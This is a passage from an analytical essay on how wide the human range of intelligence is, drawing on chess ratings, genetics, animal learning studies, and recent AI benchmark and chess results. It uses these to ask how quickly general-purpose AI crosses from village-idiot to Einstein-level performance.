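| Unexplained | 660 |
| Total | 2,070 |

Practice accounts for more than half of this total, and almost a third remains unexplained. The unexplained part could include better coaching, stronger motivation and talents that intelligence tests don't measure. But the division is only a rough illustration. It assumes that the effects of practice and ability add up, whereas the Austrian study suggests that each increases the effect of the other. Carlsen's ability and study time are guesses. The children's gain probably overstates what an average child would achieve, because it leaves out those who gave up within ten years. Some of that gain may also come from growing up rather than from chess.

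### Why the estimate for ability could be too low

Most studies of ranked players cover only a small part of the range of chess skill. If everyone in a sample plays at about the same level, even a strong influence on skill will be hard to see. In Burgoyne and colleagues' meta-analysis, the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of only 148 points. There is a standard correction for this:

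corrected *r* = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *u* is the standard deviation in the wider population divided by the standard deviation in the sample. For ranked players, *r* is .14. If the wider population has the German standard deviation of 389, *u* is 2.63 and the corrected correlation is .35. If its standard deviation is the 200 points that Elo's system assumes, the corrected correlation is .19. The correction assumes that the relationship between ability and skill is the same at every level, so it will overstate the correlation if beginners have low ratings mainly because they have not practised.

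The players in these studies were also unusually intelligent, with an average IQ of 120.5 in the five studies that reported full IQ scores. That is higher than about 91% of the general population. The scores varied about as much as in the general population, so the studies contain very few people with an IQ below 80. Predicting the rating of someone with an IQ of 55 from these studies means extending the trend far beyond the data. If low intelligence lowers ratings more than high intelligence raises them, the true gap is wider than 430 points.

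Measurement error also makes the estimate slightly too low. If chess ratings and intelligence tests both had a reliability of .90, correcting for the error would raise the correlation from .24 to about .27. The rating difference predicted by six standard deviations of intelligence would then rise from 432 to 480 points.

### Why it could be too high

If more intelligent people practise more, the correlation of .24 includes some of the effect of practice. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a correlation of .2 with practice, and that each standard deviation of practice raises ratings by half a standard deviation. Practice would then account for .2 × .5, or .10, of the correlation. With the remaining .14, a difference of six standard deviations in intelligence would correspond to about 250 rating points instead of 430.

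Subtracting the effect of extra practice makes sense only if the aim is to compare people after the same training. It is also hard to do accurately, because people don't remember their practice well. Someone who has played for thirty years can only guess how many hours he studied as a teenager. Random errors in these guesses make practice look less important than it is, so an analysis that tries to hold practice equal may credit some of its effect to intelligence. But strong players may assume they must have practised a lot, which Hambrick and colleagues warn could make practice look more important than it is.

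*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of reasoning, planning and numerical ability. People who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing. This explanation is more likely than chess raising people's scores, because research on other skills gives little reason to think that learning chess improves thinking in general.

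Rating records include only people who chose to play, which also affects the estimate. Someone with an IQ of 70 who tries chess at school and soon gives it up never gets a rating, so these studies can't show how well that person would have played after ten years of lessons. A fairer test would give a random sample of adults the same lessons for several years and compare their ratings with intelligence scores taken beforehand.

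## Why people with similar brains can perform so differently

German players who took up tournament chess as young children had ratings with a standard deviation of 308 points after ten years of play. Unequal practice explains some of that spread, but the studies of intelligence and learning speed suggest that people would differ even if they all trained the same way. Grace thinks such differences are unsurprising even if human brains have nearly the same design, as Yudkowsky argues, because a slow thinker may have a damaged copy of a good brain.

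### Damaged copies of a good design

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some can drive at a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely move. Their owner is building another car herself, which is still slower than any in the yard. She reasons that because the cars are so similar, once her car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be racing along.

She mistakenly treats equal speeds as equal progress. The slow rocket car may have a broken fuel tank. Almost all the work of designing a fast car is already done, so a mechanic could make this one fast in an afternoon. The home-made car has no such design, and Grace suggests that making it as fast could take two centuries. An AI that performs as well as a severely impaired person may likewise be far from matching a healthy one.

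Her other example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass living humans. The inference still fails if a defender of the narrow-range claim limits the comparison to working brains, because the car with the broken fuel tank still runs.

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett uses an analogy to explain why some people can't learn calculus however hard they try. He imagines 100 identical machines that make widgets at the same pace until a different random part is broken in each. Although their designs are still almost identical, some machines stop, some slow down, some fail now and then, and some carry on because the broken part didn't matter.

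Barnett expects people with no "broken parts" to learn about equally well, though he adds that no such people exist. This is hard to test because he counts so much as a broken part, including putting off work to read Reddit and losing concentration in a dull lecture. If every shortcoming counts, anyone who learns slowly must have a broken part, and no observation could contradict him.

Machines can also perform badly when most of what they need to perform well is already in place. When AlphaZero began training, it played at random, but its designers had already done nearly all the work needed for superhuman chess. Performance alone doesn't show whether a weak AI is close to a strong one, because that depends on why it is weak.

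### Mutation and selection

Harmful mutations could be the broken parts. Everyone inherits some from their parents and acquires a few new ones, and together they make up a person's mutational load. Natural selection removes them, but mutation keeps adding more.

A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose that mutation turns a working copy of a gene into a harmful variant with probability *μ* in each generation. Carriers have slightly fewer children, so selection removes a fraction *s* of the existing harmful copies. While the variant is rare, its frequency *q* changes in each generation by

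*μ* − *sq*

If *q* is below *μ*/*s*, mutation adds copies of the variant faster than selection removes them, and the variant spreads. If *q* is above *μ*/*s*, the variant becomes rarer. Its frequency therefore settles at *q* = *μ*/*s*.

Suppose a gene mutates into a harmful variant at a rate of one in 100,000, and selection removes 0.1% of the harmful copies in each generation. The variant then settles at a frequency of 1%. If 5,000 genes affect intelligence in this way, each person has 10,000 copies of them, of which 100 are harmful on average. This number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so most people carry between 80 and 120 harmful variants. If each variant lowers IQ by 1.5 points, the standard deviation of intelligence is 15 points, the same as on a modern IQ test.

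More generally, if *n* genes affect ability and each harmful variant lowers it by *a* points, then

standard deviation of ability ≈ *a* × √(2*nμ*/*s*)

If selection acts on these variants only because they lower ability, then *s* = *ka*, where *k* is the strength of selection against losing one point, and the standard deviation becomes √(2*nμa*/*k*). AI Impacts similarly states that the balance depends only on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the harm that an average mutation does. The formula also includes the number of genes, but has no term for how hard the brain was to design.

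Design difficulty could still affect variation in intelligence indirectly. Grace makes an exception for cases where the harm from a single mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. A brain that was harder to design might also need more genes, which would give mutation more targets. Her argument also depends on harmful mutations causing much of the variation in intelligence. Illness, upbringing and chance events during development, which the model leaves out, also make people differ.

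The model's picture of the best humans differs from Barnett's. In the example, an average person scores 150 points, or ten standard deviations, below someone with no harmful variants. Even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry more than 40 such variants. The most intelligent people would therefore have fewer harmful variants than the rest of us, but would still score far below someone with none.

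*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* cites a calculation by Stephen Hsu, who suggests that genetic engineering could eventually produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. The model gives that figure if the average person carries 10,000 harmful variants, because the gap in standard deviations is the square root of the number of variants. Alexander finds the result absurd at first sight. The calculation assumes that removing each variant keeps adding the same amount of intelligence, even at levels far beyond any observed.

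### Inferences in both directions

If mutations alone could make people differ greatly in intelligence, their differences are weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve. Suppose there is a 50% chance that mutations alone would produce a spread as wide as the one we see. A wide spread is then between 50% and 100% likely on any theory of AI progress, so observing it can at most double the odds of one theory against another. If the chance is 80%, the odds can rise by at most a quarter. Grace thinks that, without further research, we shouldn't assume this chance is very low.

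Her argument undercuts both the inference from similar brains to fast AI progress and the inference from wide human variation to slow progress. The fastest car in the yard may be a hundred times as fast as the slowest, but an inventor can't infer from this how long it will take to get from one speed to the other. The inventor might spend years on small improvements, or might discover the rocket engine and surpass every car in the yard at once.

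Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range. This is separate evidence because it comes from the history of machines, with human ratings marking only the start and the finish. The damaged-copy argument therefore does not change the measured crossing time, but it removes one reason to dismiss it as a fluke, the assumption that similar brains must perform at levels close together in difficulty.

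AI Impacts suggests other facts about people that would be more informative. If new changes in the brain's architecture were quickly making humans more intelligent, that would suggest such improvements are fairly easy to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, we might expect machines to gain a lot from extra computing power.

### Brains that were not built for chess

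Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutational load, but he thinks this one leaves too much out. It explains why people differ from one another, yet the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. His complaint is fair, because the formula gives the spread of human ability in points, and nobody knows how many points below us a mouse would be.

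One of Alexander's alternatives is that human brains are powerful but poorly suited to chess. To catch a ball, a brain must in effect solve complicated equations within milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It performs a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is.

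On this theory, weak players work out chess moves by a clumsy general-purpose method, while strong players have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. Chess masters do report that they simply see patterns on the board. A mouse doesn't have even the clumsy method. The human range in chess would then be wide because the worst players are about as bad as possible, even if their brains are nearly as good as a master's.

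The ratings partly support this. A beginner rated 800 is 323 to 595 points above a player who moves at random. If perfect play is rated 3,600, the beginner is 10% to 18% of the way from random to perfect play, so the weakest humans are near the bottom. But the theory doesn't explain why some people find the better method and others don't. Practice is an obvious candidate. If practice is the reason, the theory adds a mechanism to Barnett's account and isn't an alternative to it.

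Alexander himself raises driving as an objection. It relies on recognizing objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do, so people should all be about equally good at it. But his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had for some time remained better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best. He concluded that the range of human ability must be wide even for tasks that suit our brains.

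His example is weaker than it looks. The bad drivers he mentions are drunk people and untrained children, who drive worse than competent adults because of alcohol or lack of practice rather than lower native ability. A technology can also stall inside a narrow range, so the stall doesn't show how wide the range is.

The size of the gap also depends on how we measure it. Suppose one driver makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles and another every 100,000. The safer driver is ten times as good if we count mistakes, but the two drive 99.99% and 99.999% of their miles without one. People may be almost equally good at seeing and steering and still differ greatly in how often they crash.

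### Uneven skills

Uneven skills may have kept chess programs at human level for longer, and Alexander applies the same idea to driving. He thought self-driving cars already judged distances and reacted better than people, but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. In chess, people could still use "anti-computer" strategies long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and teams of humans and computers could outplay either alone.

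Uneven skills can lengthen the time a machine takes to cross the human range. Suppose overall performance is the average of two skills, humans range from 40 to 60 overall, and a machine scores a constant 80 on one skill. It enters the human range when its other skill is at 0 and leaves when that skill reaches 40. If that skill improves by two points a year, the crossing takes 20 years. A machine that improved at both skills at that rate would take ten years.

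This explains a slow crossing of the human range without any claim about human brains. It works less well for tasks where one weakness is enough to cause failure, since fast reactions don't help a self-driving car that fails to detect ice.

### Humans far above other animals

Alexander's boldest suggestion is that humans may be so far above other animals that even small differences between people are large by comparison. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, a person with a damaged brain could score a quarter of what Einstein does and still be well above a chimpanzee. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and keeps the same pace, it will take 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

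Alexander looks for support in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract the scores (5 points against 2), but smaller if you divide them (a factor of three against a factor of five). He doesn't know which comparison to use.

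Brain volume raises the same problem. In his sample of 46 men, the largest brain was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres bigger than a chimpanzee's. He considers these two gaps roughly equal. But the largest human brain was only 1.43 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest was two to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He adds that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient rather than smaller, so volume would understate how much people differ.

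His comparison with whales also depends on the unit. He observes that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, which is true if the difference is measured in tonnes. If it is measured as a ratio, the elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as the bacterium, while the whales are fairly similar.

If the theory is right, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross the human range in areas such as scientific planning or political judgement, as it did in chess. But evolution produced humans from ape-like ancestors quickly, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He concedes that chess engines and self-driving cars did not develop this way.

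Barnett finds the theory plausible in some domains but not compelling overall. He accepts, though, that humans are "lightyears above many animals" in learning ability, which would create a huge gap between humans and those animals even if humans differed little from one another.

### Ratios between the best and the worst

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used IQ tests, looked for a common measure of human differences. For his 1935 book he collected about 90 large studies of physical and mental traits. In each he compared the 2nd and the 999th person out of every thousand, leaving out the most extreme cases, and divided the larger value by the smaller. William Stephenson's review, *The Range of Human Capacities*, gives some of the results:

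| Trait | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Substitution test (a learning task) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than we usually believe. He also thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than other very able people, but that this advantage leads to vast differences in what they produce.

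If machines improved at card sorting by doubling their speed every 18 months, they would cross a 2.5-fold range in two years. This is the best case for a fast crossing, but it only applies to traits with meaningful ratios. Height and card-sorting speed have a true zero, so one person can be twice as tall or twice as fast as another. Modern IQ scores have no true zero, so their ratios depend on the scale test designers choose. Designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which puts people three standard deviations below and above the average at 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6. If they had chosen 500 and 100 instead, the same people would score 200 and 800, a ratio of 4. The ratio for body temperature also depends on the scale. A range from 36 to 37.4 degrees Celsius gives a ratio of 1.04, but the same temperatures in kelvin give less than 1.005.

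Stephenson raised a related objection using his own data. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entry to University College London, and their scores ranged from 50 to 400, an eightfold difference. Weak students ran out of time on almost every question, while strong ones kept adding correct answers. Stephenson argued that a longer test with more questions would widen the range, and that testing a broader group of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. He accepted Wechsler's ratios for physical traits but expected much larger ones for mental abilities. He too believed, however, that people exaggerate the gap between themselves and a genius.

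AI Impacts lists some larger ratios. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, so there is no finite ratio between the highest and lowest scores. These figures measure what people produce, which also depends on training and opportunity, and AI Impacts does not attribute them simply to general ability.

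In chess, a small ratio in quality of play can produce a very large ratio in results. Kenneth Regan's measurements, extended to the whole human range, suggest that a beginner loses less than four times as much value per move as a champion, which is close to Wechsler's figure for the substitution test. Yet the champion would outscore the beginner by 100,000 to 1. Wechsler's finding is therefore compatible with a very wide range of results, and we can't use it to predict whether a machine's progress will follow the small ratio or the large one.

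### Learning trials in monkeys, apes and people

The number of trials needed to learn a puzzle has a true zero, and psychologists can give the same puzzle to different species. In the 1960s experiment on picking out the odd object, monkeys needed 1,470 trials and the best humans needed 138. Other experiments with this type of puzzle produce very different gaps.

Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave 60 college students puzzles of this kind. On each trial, a student saw three objects, pressed the panel showing the one they thought was correct, and saw a green light if they were right. Ten students did each of the six versions. In the easiest, the odd object differed from two identical ones in colour, shape and size. In the hardest, all three objects differed from one another in two of these respects, and the odd one could be identified only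 by the remaining respect. The median student needed between 9 and 23.5 trials, depending on the version.

Squirrel monkeys needed an average of 970 trials on the easiest version (Thomas and Frost, 1983, *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*). The students' median on that version was 9.5 trials, so they were about a hundred times as fast. In the 1960s figures, the best humans were only about eleven times as fast as the monkeys.

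The hundredfold gap is also an unfair comparison because the students had to get nine out of ten right, while the monkeys had to get 36 out of 40 right in a single session. If the students had needed 40 trials to meet the monkeys' standard, the ratio would fall to about 24 to 1. But the monkeys had already practised on ten simpler puzzles, so the figure of 970 trials underestimates the training they needed.

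The puzzle is also too easy to measure differences among adults, so it makes people look alike, while chess makes them look very different. Nobody could finish in fewer than nine trials, and 22 of the 60 students finished in exactly nine. Some of those 22 may have thought much faster than others, but the test couldn't detect it. On the two hardest versions, four students never reached the standard, including three who were given 65 trials on the hardest.

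Prior experience matters too. Thomas and Frost describe a 1968 study of a harder version in which only subjects with earlier training on such puzzles succeeded. In another experiment, cats and raccoons did no better than chance after 4,800 trials. But the experimenters used only nine objects, so an object rewarded on one trial could be wrong on another, which may have confused the animals.

Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, warns against ranking species by such numbers, because they also reflect eyesight, motivation and the ability to handle the equipment. For example, squirrel monkeys have different colour vision from most people, and Noble and Thomas think this may be why the monkeys and the students found different versions of the puzzle harder. Thomas believes it is fairly easy to find conditions that suit one species, but perhaps impossible to make conditions equally fair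 to several. He prefers to compare species by the kinds of task they can learn at all. This would rank them but would not measure the distances between them.

Results from simpler tasks support his warning. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* reports that spider monkeys needed an average of 177 trials to learn which of two images earned a reward. Earlier studies of similar tasks found averages of 400 trials for mice, 640 for rats, and 300 and 1,260 for two groups of chimpanzees. The slower group of chimpanzees needed about three times as many trials as the mice.

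Fish can outperform apes if the task suits them. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, and they benefit from serving visiting fish before residents, because visitors leave if they have to wait. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* imitated this with two plates of food, one of which was removed if the animal ate from the other first. All six adult wrasse learned within 100 trials to start with the plate that might disappear. Two of four chimpanzees did so, and none of the capuchins or orang-utans. If a task that suits a fish can put it ahead of an ape, then we can't use the gap between monkeys and people on one puzzle to measure the gap between the village idiot and Einstein.

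## Whether general-purpose AI crosses the human range as slowly as chess programs did

Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, but they could only play chess, and the narrow-range claim is about general intelligence. Language models are a fairer test because one model can write programs, prove theorems and play chess without anyone building an expert's knowledge of each task into it. If such models had gone from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in a few weeks, the claim, read as a prediction that AI will cross the human range quickly, would be right, however slow the chess programs were.

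### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of "youthful idealism", but argued that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He added that his peers had made a clear bet against him on this point and that he had won.

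Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, and counting back from 2025 gives 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. But Yudkowsky also wrote that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. If so, AI had been crossing the human range for about a year when he wrote, and nobody could yet say how long it would take.

By the same measure, the chess programs' 49 years are 65% of AI's history, so general models look much faster. But a share of calendar time can mislead when effort grows quickly. If the effort put into AI had doubled every year, the last five and a quarter years would account for 97% of all the effort so far.

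Five years is also much longer than Yudkowsky once led people to expect. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point shoot far past everything else "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former employee of his institute recalled that people there expected AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Another participant in the same online discussion replied that even ten more years would look almost like a vertical line. That is true on a chart of the whole history of AI, but a prediction of weeks would still be wrong.

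### Explanations for the slower crossing

Some participants thought Yudkowsky had nothing to concede. They took *My Childhood Role Model* to say that familiar differences in intelligence tell us little about how much intelligence is possible above the human level. On this reading, the speed of recent progress has no bearing on the essay's claim. The critic who had started the discussion accepted this and apologized for misreading him. But Yudkowsky then wrote that the critic had read his concession correctly, and that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

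One participant saw AI models as evidence for the essay, because the best and the mediocre ones have nearly the same architecture and training, apart from small improvements, yet perform very differently. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein differ only by "engine tweaks". But similar designs don't guarantee that AI will cross the human range quickly, because finding the right tweaks can take years.

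Another participant attributed the slow crossing to training data. In this account, training takes a network from random settings to roughly ordinary human performance within months, because the internet is full of ordinary people's writing. Nobody can collect as much text by people as able as Einstein, so further gains depend on new research. This shortage of examples, rather than a wide human range, makes the crossing take years. The participant also suspected that language models don't think as people do, and expected the chart to prove accurate once developers build an AI that does.

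A different explanation is that models know a great deal but learn poorly. If performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, developers can make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge. But each addition improves performance only a little, so progress is slow. Patel supports part of this explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from small amounts of data, and attributes most of their progress to more and better data and the computing power used to produce that data.

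Someone objected that researchers had hardly tried to make models learn from less data, and that language models are perhaps 10 to 100 times smaller than human brains. Larger networks learn more from each example. How much this could help depends on the scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and training data. The version that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

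Here loss measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and *A* and *B* are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between size and data to minimize loss, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large, and therefore with about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5).

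Under this law, size alone can't close a thousands-fold gap in learning efficiency, like the one Barnett described between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. But the equation describes one way of training, and its constants would be different for a better learning algorithm.

Another participant doubted that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge. In experiments, human infants outperform chimpanzees more at copying others than at solving problems on their own. If much of human intelligence consists of learning other people's methods, a model that learns those methods from text isn't merely making up for a lack of intelligence.

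### Has progress slowed near the human level?

Both the data explanation and the knowledge explanation suggest that progress should become harder at some point. Another participant denied that it had, citing the time horizons published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that these horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently.

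The participant who had blamed the data replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from nothing to roughly human performance, while each later gain requires people to improve the method. The two sides may agree on the facts. One is comparing successive models, and the other is comparing the gain within a training run with the gain between models. Similarly, AlphaZero's four hours were a single training run, while the chess programs' 49 years spanned a series of programs that people improved.

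Later evidence suggests that progress between models has not slowed. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, finds a clear acceleration since 2024, starting around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

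This doesn't rule out a shortage of expert data, because most of the measurements come from programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can often check an answer, so developers can train models by trial and error without a human example to copy. Epoch AI warns that tasks with answers that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see |
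|---|---|
| Models run out of expert examples | Slow progress on tasks without checkable answers, and faster progress elsewhere |
| Knowledge hides weak learning | Poor results when a model and a person get the same small amount of new material |
| Progress is smooth | Similar growth before and after the human level on all kinds of tasks |

Tests on unfamiliar tasks are relevant to the second row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A model that learned as badly as some participants suggested in 2025 should have failed it. However, a developer can train a model on many similar games beforehand, so a high score doesn't show how much experience the model needed in total. A better test would be to invent a new subject, give a person and a model the same textbook and exercises, and then compare how well they do.

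### Dating the crossing

METR's time horizons show how fast models improve but not when they entered the human range. METR compares models with skilled people, so its scale doesn't show where the village idiot or Einstein would fall. GPT-3 could do tasks that take a person about nine seconds. The best model of March 2025 could do tasks that take about an hour, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR also reports that these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. That puts them well up the human range in software, but not necessarily at the top, since skilled people aren't always the best in the world.

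Mathematics has a clearer upper end. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote the benchmark's 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. If we treat each problem as an opponent and each solution as a win, Elo's formula converts the scores into rating gains:

| Date | Model | Score | Elo points gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
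| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 180 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 245 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 730 |

The total gain is 1,155 points in 14 months, while chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year. The last step is imprecise because a few problems make a large difference near the top of the score range. A final score of 95% would lower the total by about 130 points. Epoch had also revised the problem set by September. As with chess and Go, equal Elo gains on two different tasks need not represent equal gains in ability.

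OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch AI uses for scoring, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, which is a reason to doubt that this model benefited from the access.

These 14 months cover only the top of the human range. Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so a model could surpass the village idiot and the average student long before it solved any of the problems.

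AI has also solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In early December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. If Einstein represents the best humans can do, AI has reached his level in at least some of mathematics.

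GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a selection of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. It had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. The score is low but not subhuman, since no mathematician had solved any of the 68. Erdős problems were among the first open questions in mathematics that AI solved (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Comparing the model with the best humans would require giving mathematicians the same problems and a similar budget.

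### Why the start date is disputed

The length of the crossing depends mostly on when AI reached the village idiot's level. Taking the two start dates that follow from Yudkowsky's remarks, and two of the mathematical results as possible end dates, gives these figures:

| AI reaches the village idiot's level | Years to the unit distance result (May 2026) | Years to the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) |
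|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 | 2.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

People who care about practical work might date the start of the crossing later. In the 2025 discussion, one participant doubted that AI could yet work alone as well as the worst human professionals in many jobs, even though it was better at most of the individual tasks. Therapy and tutoring seemed to be exceptions. If this is the right standard, AI had not entered the human range in most professions by 2025, so its success in mathematics can't mark the end of the crossing.

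Others questioned whether language models belonged on the scale. One participant objected that doing well on tests is different from having the abilities that let humans transform the world, and asked for evidence that the models of 2025 had those abilities at the village idiot's level. By that standard, there is still no agreement that AI has begun to cross the human range.

AI's uneven abilities make it harder to date when it enters and leaves the human range. A model can surpass every mathematician at some proofs while failing at tasks that a child can do. Suppose there are ten skills, AI takes two years to cross the human range in each, and it enters the range one year later in each skill than in the one before. The crossing then takes two years if measured in one skill and 11 years if measured across all ten. Both figures are accurate, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single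 scale of intelligence matters in practice when measuring how long the crossing takes.

### How well language models play chess

Chess allows a direct comparison between general models and specialized programs. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* tests language models against each other and against engines with known ratings on Lichess. The model receives the position and the moves so far, and answers with a move. If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The scale is set so that a player who moves at random has a rating of 400.

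On the list as it stood on 15 November 2026, the best language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a rating of 2,243. The models that held the top rating when they came out were:

| Release | Model | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 |
| September 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1,643 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,963 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,178 |
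| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,243 |

Lichess ratings run higher than those of the international federation, so the list converts them. Gemini 4 Carbon's converted rating is about 2,132, a little below master level and 750 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1,996 converts to about 1,763, and the 1,867 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 converts to about 1,652. The model that solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems therefore plays chess at the level of a decent club player.

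These figures are uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon had played 13 games, and the 95% confidence interval for its rating runs from 2,038 to 2,449. Ratings for the same model also differ widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2,178 on this list, 1,869 on a leaderboard cited by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, and 1,149 on another benchmark. OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition tournament in August 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1,686, according to Chessdom (2025), but its rating on the Lichess-based list is 1,334.

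Illegal moves are one reason for such disagreements. At its medium setting, Gemini 3 Pro's first attempt was legal 95.2% of the time. If one in ten of its second attempts also failed and a game lasted 40 moves, it would forfeit about 17.5% of its games, however well it played in the rest. Even against the random mover, it couldn't score more than 82.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 269 points and a rating of at most 669. Against a player rated 1,600 whom it would otherwise match, it would score about 41%, which corresponds to a rating of about 1,540. Its rating would therefore depend on its opponents, whereas Elo's formula assumes that one number can predict results against everyone.

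Even with these errors, language models have improved at chess much faster than the early programs did. They went from below the random mover to near master level between March 2023 and November 2026, while the specialized programs took 26 years to get from 800 points to master level. In the 38 months since September 2023, the best language model's rating has risen by 600 points, or about 190 a year. If that pace continued, the remaining 750 points would take another four years, and the whole crossing about seven. But more than half of the 600-point gain came with one release, and the most recent increase, 65 points, is well within the margin of error.

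### Chess training or general ability?

A language model's chess rating reflects more than general ability, because its training text includes recorded games and books about chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model, is far weaker than its successors at almost everything else, yet its chess rating of 1,643 is more than 1,100 points above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. General ability can't explain that gap. A more likely explanation is that the older model had learned to continue written records of games, and that training for conversation and problem-solving weakened this tendency in later models.

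Varying how long the same model thinks holds its chess training constant. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 with minimal thinking and 1,866 at its medium setting, so the extra 1,538 points come from reasoning during the game. However, some of this gain comes from making fewer illegal moves, and developers may have included chess problems when they trained the model to reason. More thinking also doesn't always help, since GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at its low setting and 378 at its high one.

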